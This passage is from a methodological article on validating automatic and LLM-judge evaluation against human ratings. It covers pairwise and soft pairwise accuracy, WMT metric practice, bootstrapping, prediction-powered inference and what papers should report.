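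They base this partly on all three correlations being statistically significant, which they take as a sign of systematic differences and not random error. But significance suggests only that the judges agree at least slightly. It doesn't explain why they mostly disagree. Having each judge score the same cards again would show how much of the disagreement is random.

Whether averaging helps depends on how accurate the judges are. If k judges' scores have equal spread, then

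average's correlation with quality = c × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)]

where c is the judges' average correlation with quality and r̄ is their average correlation with each other. The part under the root is the formula for effective votes from the previous section. Suppose three judges each correlate with quality at 0.5. If they correlate with each other at 0.25, as they would with independent errors, their average correlates with quality at 0.71. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, the figure is only 0.52. Low correlations between judges are therefore an advantage if every judge is reasonably accurate. But r̄ can also be low because one judge is poor, and that judge lowers c.

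Data from Zhang and colleagues help distinguish these cases. Two PhD students scored a separate set of cards, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.44.

| Judge | Correlation with first annotator | Correlation with second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.09 | 0.19 |

If the average of the two annotators is the standard, the formula gives about 0.69 for Llama alone, 0.75 for Llama and Qwen3 together, and 0.68 for all three. Adding GPT-OSS therefore cancels the gain from adding Qwen3. GPT-OSS would improve the judges' average only if its correlation with the annotators' average were about 0.32 or more, but it is 0.16. The calculation is rough because the correlations between judges come from a different set of cards. It also assumes that the annotators are a good standard. If GPT-OSS detected real faults that both annotators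 missed, including it could be justified, but the data contain no evidence of this.

Including GPT-OSS in the average may do less harm when the aim is to compare methods. Zhang and colleagues had the judges and annotators score the same 100 cards in three versions, an unedited draft and one version from each of two AI editors. Both annotators and the other two judges put the draft last by more than half a point out of 5. GPT-OSS gave all three versions almost the same average, between 2.90 and 3.02, with the draft in the middle. Because its scores are nearly constant, adding them to the average shrinks the gaps between versions but doesn't change their order. The lead of one editor over the other falls from 0.11 points to 0.03.

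## What else should be measured and reported?

Researchers can check whether two evaluators rank the methods in the same order by counting the pairs of methods they order the same way. In the worked example, the evaluators agree on six of the ten pairs, but four of those six include A, which both rank last. Although r is 0.91, they agree on two pairs and disagree on two among the other four methods, which are the ones anyone would consider using. The remaining two pairs involve a tie.

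*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that two evaluators order the same way. In the example, it is 0.6 if a tie counts as a failure and 0.7 if a tie counts as half. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces its use in machine translation to a 2021 paper by Kocmi and colleagues. The case for it is that people mostly use a metric to choose between two systems. Without ties, it carries the same information as Kendall's τ, because τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1.

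One terrible method can't dominate pairwise accuracy, because it appears in only n − 1 pairs however bad it is. As an earlier section showed, one method that is ten standard deviations below 19 others can produce an r of 0.83 by itself. In that case, the evaluators agree on the 19 pairs that include it and, by chance, on about half of the other 171, so their pairwise accuracy is only about 0.55.

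However, pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, the same fault that led WMT to give up rank correlation in 2014. A simple supplement is the number of points lost when one evaluator's scores are used to choose a method and the other's to judge that choice. Evaluator 2 would choose D, which evaluator 1 gives a 7, while evaluator 1 gives its own favourite, E, an 8. If evaluator 1 is the standard, choosing by evaluator 2's scores loses one point out of ten.

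### Partial credit for close pairs

Pairwise accuracy is also coarse. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so only 92 values are possible, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics had only 11 distinct values between them, and five tied with one another.

They proposed *soft pairwise accuracy*, which takes into account how clearly each evaluator separates two systems. It starts with a permutation test for each pair:

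1. For every sentence, decide at random whether to swap the two systems' scores.
2. Compute the difference between the two resulting averages.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random differences that are at least as large as the real one.

A p-value near 0 means that the evaluator clearly prefers the first system, a value near 1 that it clearly prefers the second, and a value near 0.5 that its scores don't separate them. With one p-value from people's scores and one from the metric's, the pair earns a credit of

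1 − |p(people) − p(metric)|

Soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs. The values below are invented to show how it differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy.

| Situation | p (people) | p (metric) | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clearly prefer the first system | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Only people have a clear preference | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
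| Only the metric has a clear preference | 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Neither does, and they lean opposite ways | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Clear but opposite preferences | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.04 |

On six WMT data sets from 2022 and 2023, soft pairwise accuracy gave almost every metric its own value and increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average. It also changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the systems. These results suggest it is less noisy, but as they point out, nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so we can't directly test which measure is right.

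Soft pairwise accuracy depends partly on how clearly people can separate the systems. A metric whose p-values were all close to 0.5 would score about 0.5 if people had clear preferences on every pair, but nearly 1 if they couldn't separate any of the systems. A score of 0.9 is therefore less impressive when the systems are close. The p-values also depend on the number of sentences, so both evaluators should score the same sentences. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls the measure a heuristic because a p-value gives neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real.

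### What WMT uses now

WMT replaced Pearson's r with pairwise accuracy as its main measure for whole systems in 2021, partly because of the outlier problem that Mathur and colleagues had described. It switched to soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 and kept it in 2025, alongside a separate measure for individual translations.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) shows why one measure isn't enough. It compared 48 automatic evaluators on 16 language pairs. Large language models were the best at identifying the better system, but on individual translations they did worse than three older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, including chrF, which counts shared character sequences.

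In 2026 the order was different. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, gives WMT's official figures for eight translation directions. The measure for individual translations was now Pairwise Difference Pearson, which takes the difference between two systems' scores on the same text and correlates the metric's differences with those from human scores.

| Evaluator | Whole systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Individual translations (Pairwise Difference Pearson) |
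|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, an LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22, a trained metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi22, a trained metric that needs no reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The LLM judge led chrF by 0.034 on whole systems but by 0.135 on individual translations. In comparisons of systems, chrF's many mistakes on single texts mostly cancelled out, as did those of Thakur and colleagues' word-matching program.

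### Resampling methods as well as items

Whichever measure researchers choose, it needs an interval that reflects the choice of methods as well as the choice of items. Resampling, or *bootstrapping*, works for almost any measure:

1. Draw as many methods as there are in the study, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the items in the same way.
3. Take both evaluators' scores for the chosen methods on the chosen items, repeat any normalisation, and compute the method means and the measure.
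4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Skipping step 1 would hold the methods fixed and make the interval too narrow, as in the earlier examples.

The worked example has no separate items, but step 1 alone shows the effect. The chance that a random draw of five methods leaves out A is (4/5)⁵, or 33%, and without A the correlation can take any value from −1 to 1. Across all 3,125 possible draws, excluding the 65 in which r is undefined, the 95% interval is −0.25 to 1, compared with 0.14 to 0.99 from Fisher's formula. Neither interval is trustworthy with so few methods. If several methods use the same underlying model, researchers should draw whole families in step 1.

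Deutsch, Dror and Roth analysed resampling schemes for summarisation metrics in 2021, and WMT adopted one of their tests, PERM-BOTH, in the same year. Studies of the measures themselves often use a simpler test, PERM-INPUTS, which keeps the systems fixed. Any outlying system is therefore present in every resample, and the test can't show whether a measure would separate the same metrics on a different set of systems. This limitation applies to a comparison by Gao and colleagues that seems to favour Pearson's r. On all six of their data sets, r separated more pairs of metrics at the 5% level than soft pairwise accuracy did, for example 355 against 306 out of 465 for English–German in 2022.

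### Labelling a sample from every method

Accuracy should also be checked, because order and uncertainty don't measure it. This requires information from outside the two sets of scores, most directly a sample of outputs that trusted people have labelled.

An interval computed from an automatic evaluator's scores alone can be badly misleading. Gao and colleagues tested this with GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model to rate translations. They treated the average human difference between two systems over the full data as the true difference, then drew samples and computed a 95% interval from GEMBA's scores on each one. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. Scoring more outputs would have made the intervals narrower but no closer to the true difference.

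The labelled sample should include outputs from every method, because a judge's bias distorts the ranking only if it differs between methods. Researchers can estimate this bias for each method by averaging the judge's score minus the human score over its labelled outputs. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for a method's average is about ±0.39 points with 25 labelled outputs per method and about ±0.20 with 100. A sample of 25 per method is therefore enough to detect a large bias, but not to determine the order of two methods that are 0.2 points apart.

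It also helps to know how well one person would do in the judge's place. In 2025, WMT collected two human ratings of each translation for 14 of its 16 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues could then treat one set of ratings as a metric's scores and compare it with the other.

*Hy-MT3* compares its own LLM-based evaluator, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators on 651 pairs of translations. TransRubric chose the same translation as the reference scores in 59.9% of pairs, which was better than seven of the ten annotators, and the annotators averaged 54.7%. The reference was an average of the annotators' own scores after experts had revised them, which if anything favoured the annotators. But these figures aren't far above the 50% that guessing would achieve if there were no ties, so beating most of the annotators is a low standard. The 40% of pairs that TransRubric got wrong is a more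 useful figure.

The report also calls TransRubric far more consistent than people, because its scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the annotators. But the 3.3 comes from ten runs of the same evaluator, and the 15.6 from ten different people. For a fair comparison, one person would score the same translations ten times, or ten different judges would replace the ten runs of TransRubric.

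### How many human labels can a judge save?

Researchers don't have to choose between a small human sample and a large set of automatic scores. Gao and colleagues combine them with *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the labelled items to correct the judge. For two methods, the estimated lead of the first over the second is

λ × (judge's lead on unlabelled items) + (human lead on labelled items) − λ × (judge's lead on labelled items)

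where each lead is an average over items and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose the judge puts method 1 ahead by 0.8 points on 1,000 unlabelled items. On 100 labelled items, the judge's lead is 0.7 but the human lead is only 0.3. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.4. The labelled items show that the judge exaggerates the lead by 0.4, and the formula removes that amount. For any fixed λ the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, as long as the labelled items are a random sample.

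The best λ depends on ρ, the correlation across items between the human lead and the judge's lead. When there are many more unlabelled items than labelled ones, using the judge cuts the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². If ρ is 0.5, the cut is a quarter, so 300 labelled items with the judge are as informative as 400 without it. The cut is the same if ρ is −0.5, because the formula can also use a judge whose lead tends to move in the opposite direction to the human lead.

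An across-method correlation can't show this saving, because r in the five-method example would be 0.91 whether the judge's scores tracked people's scores on each item closely or barely at all. Gao and colleagues average ρ² over all pairs of systems and rank metrics by the result. Their ranking differs substantially from rankings based on system averages and is closer to those based on individual translations.

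On their six data sets, which had 11 to 17 systems each, the method's intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time with 20 to 200 labelled items and 800 unlabelled ones. The intervals were also narrower than those from human labels alone. The standard test can give false positives when there are few labelled items, so Gao and colleagues suggest using a permutation test instead. They also recommend having people label both systems' outputs for the same items. Using different items for each system increased the variance of the human-only estimate by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the data set.

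There is a limit to the savings when the judge is no better than the models it scores. A 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt states it in the title: "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge's verdict on each answer is also right 80% of the time. The judge is most informative if it never accepts a wrong answer, so that all its errors consist of rejecting correct ones. Its verdicts then correlate with the truth at 0.61, and it saves 0.61², or about 37%, of the labels. If the model and the judge are both right with probability p, the largest possible saving is

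(2p − 1) / 2p

which is always less than a half. A judge of this kind can't do the work of more than one extra human label for each one that researchers collect. A judge that is much more accurate than the model can save more.

### Outputs with a known order

Researchers can also test evaluators on outputs they can rank by expected quality in advance, for example from how the outputs were made. In *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) had four Llama 3 models of increasing size simplify 260 difficult sentences, assuming that larger models write better simplifications. They could then test any metric by checking whether its scores rose with model size.

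They checked the assumption on 20 of the sentences. Three experts rated all four simplifications of each, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.759 with model size. This supports the order as a general tendency, but a smaller model still did better in many cases. The models also range widely in size, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so passing the test doesn't show that a metric can distinguish between two strong models. Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in style as well as quality, so a judge that favoured the larger models' style would pass too.

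Researchers can avoid this last problem by creating texts whose order of quality they already know. They can take one method's outputs and make three damaged copies of each, for example with one, two and four facts changed. Length, style and topic stay almost the same, so an evaluator that orders the four versions correctly must be responding to the errors. Balog and colleagues' data similarly include artificial search rankings with deliberate mistakes.

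The reverse test checks for shared bias. Researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as adding sentences that repeat what an answer already contains, and check whether the scores rise. If both evaluators score the padded answers higher, part of their correlation across real methods may come from a shared preference for length. Lavie and colleagues report that research teams built "challenge sets" to find such weaknesses, and found that fluent but irrelevant text could fool automatic evaluators and that the evaluators had a systematic gender bias.

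Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. An evaluator that can't tell a text from a copy with four false statements planted in it is unsuitable for judging accuracy, even if its r is high.

### Adding a third evaluator

With three evaluators, it is possible to estimate each one's accuracy without any reference labels, if their errors are independent. Call the evaluators' correlations with true quality a, b and c. As before, independent errors mean that

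r(AB) = a·b, r(AC) = a·c and r(BC) = b·c

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a², so

a = √[r(AB)·r(AC) / r(BC)]

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.8, and C correlates at 0.6 with each of them. Then a is √(0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6), or 0.89. By the same method, b is also 0.89 and c is 0.67, which would make C the least accurate of the three.

The calculation fails if two of the evaluators share an error. Suppose that A and B are LLM judges that each correlate with quality at 0.70. If their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at 0.49, but a shared preference for long answers raises this to 0.8. C is a panel of experts that correlates with quality at 0.86, so it correlates with each judge at 0.70 × 0.86, or about 0.6. These are the same three correlations as before, so the formula still gives 0.89 for the judges and 0.67 for the experts, although the experts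 are the most accurate.

Something like this happens with Tiwari's two small judges. LLaMA and Qwen correlate at 0.531 with each other, and at 0.275 and 0.340 respectively with people. From these correlations, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.66 for LLaMA, 0.81 for Qwen and only 0.42 for the nine people, although the people agreed almost perfectly with one another.

A fourth evaluator makes it possible to detect some shared errors. If all errors are independent, three products must be equal:

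r(AB)·r(CD) = r(AC)·r(BD) = r(AD)·r(BC)

If the example with the two LLM judges also includes an automatic test, D, that correlates with quality at 0.8 and has independent errors, the first product is 0.55 and the other two are 0.34. This suggests that A and B or C and D have something extra in common. If the researchers have reason to think that the experts' errors are independent of the automatic test's, they can use those two evaluators to estimate A's accuracy, which gives the correct 0.70. But the products would also be equal if all four evaluators shared the same bias and nothing else besides quality, so choosing evaluators that work in different ways still helps.

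The estimate also needs many methods. With ten, an observed r(BC) of 0.6 has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.89. If r(BC) came out at 0.4 while the other two correlations stayed the same, the formula would give A an impossible accuracy of 1.10.

### What to report

A paper that uses an across-method correlation should give readers the following:

- A scatter plot with a name on every point, and a table of the means behind it. The plot shows outliers, curves and groups of related methods, and the table lets readers check the result. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had an LLM judge rate the coherence of six models' dialogues in several languages. They report a Kendall's τ of −0.06 between the Estonian and Hungarian rankings and conclude that the judge's assessment of coherence breaks down across languages. But their published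 averages put 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order in both languages, with one pair reversed and one tied, so τ should be about 0.83. The reported figure must come from some other calculation.
- The number of methods, how many underlying models they use, and what r is without each method in turn.
- How the researchers chose the items. In 2025, for example, WMT collected human ratings only for the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, in order to bring out differences between systems.
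- The exact normalisation, including whether it used one scale per evaluator, rater, item or method.
- The level of the correlation. "Pearson correlation with human scores" could mean across methods, within methods, within items or pooled.
- A 95% interval, and whether it allows for other methods, other items or both.
- The average difference between the evaluators before standardising, on a common scale, with a measure of agreement if anyone will use the scores themselves.
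- The source of any reference labels: who gave them, how many people rated each output, and whether a model helped. While teams were submitting entries in 2026, WMT (2026) showed them correlations with automatically generated stand-ins for human scores, and warned that these didn't reflect the official results. A paper that quoted such a figure without naming its source would seem to report agreement with people.
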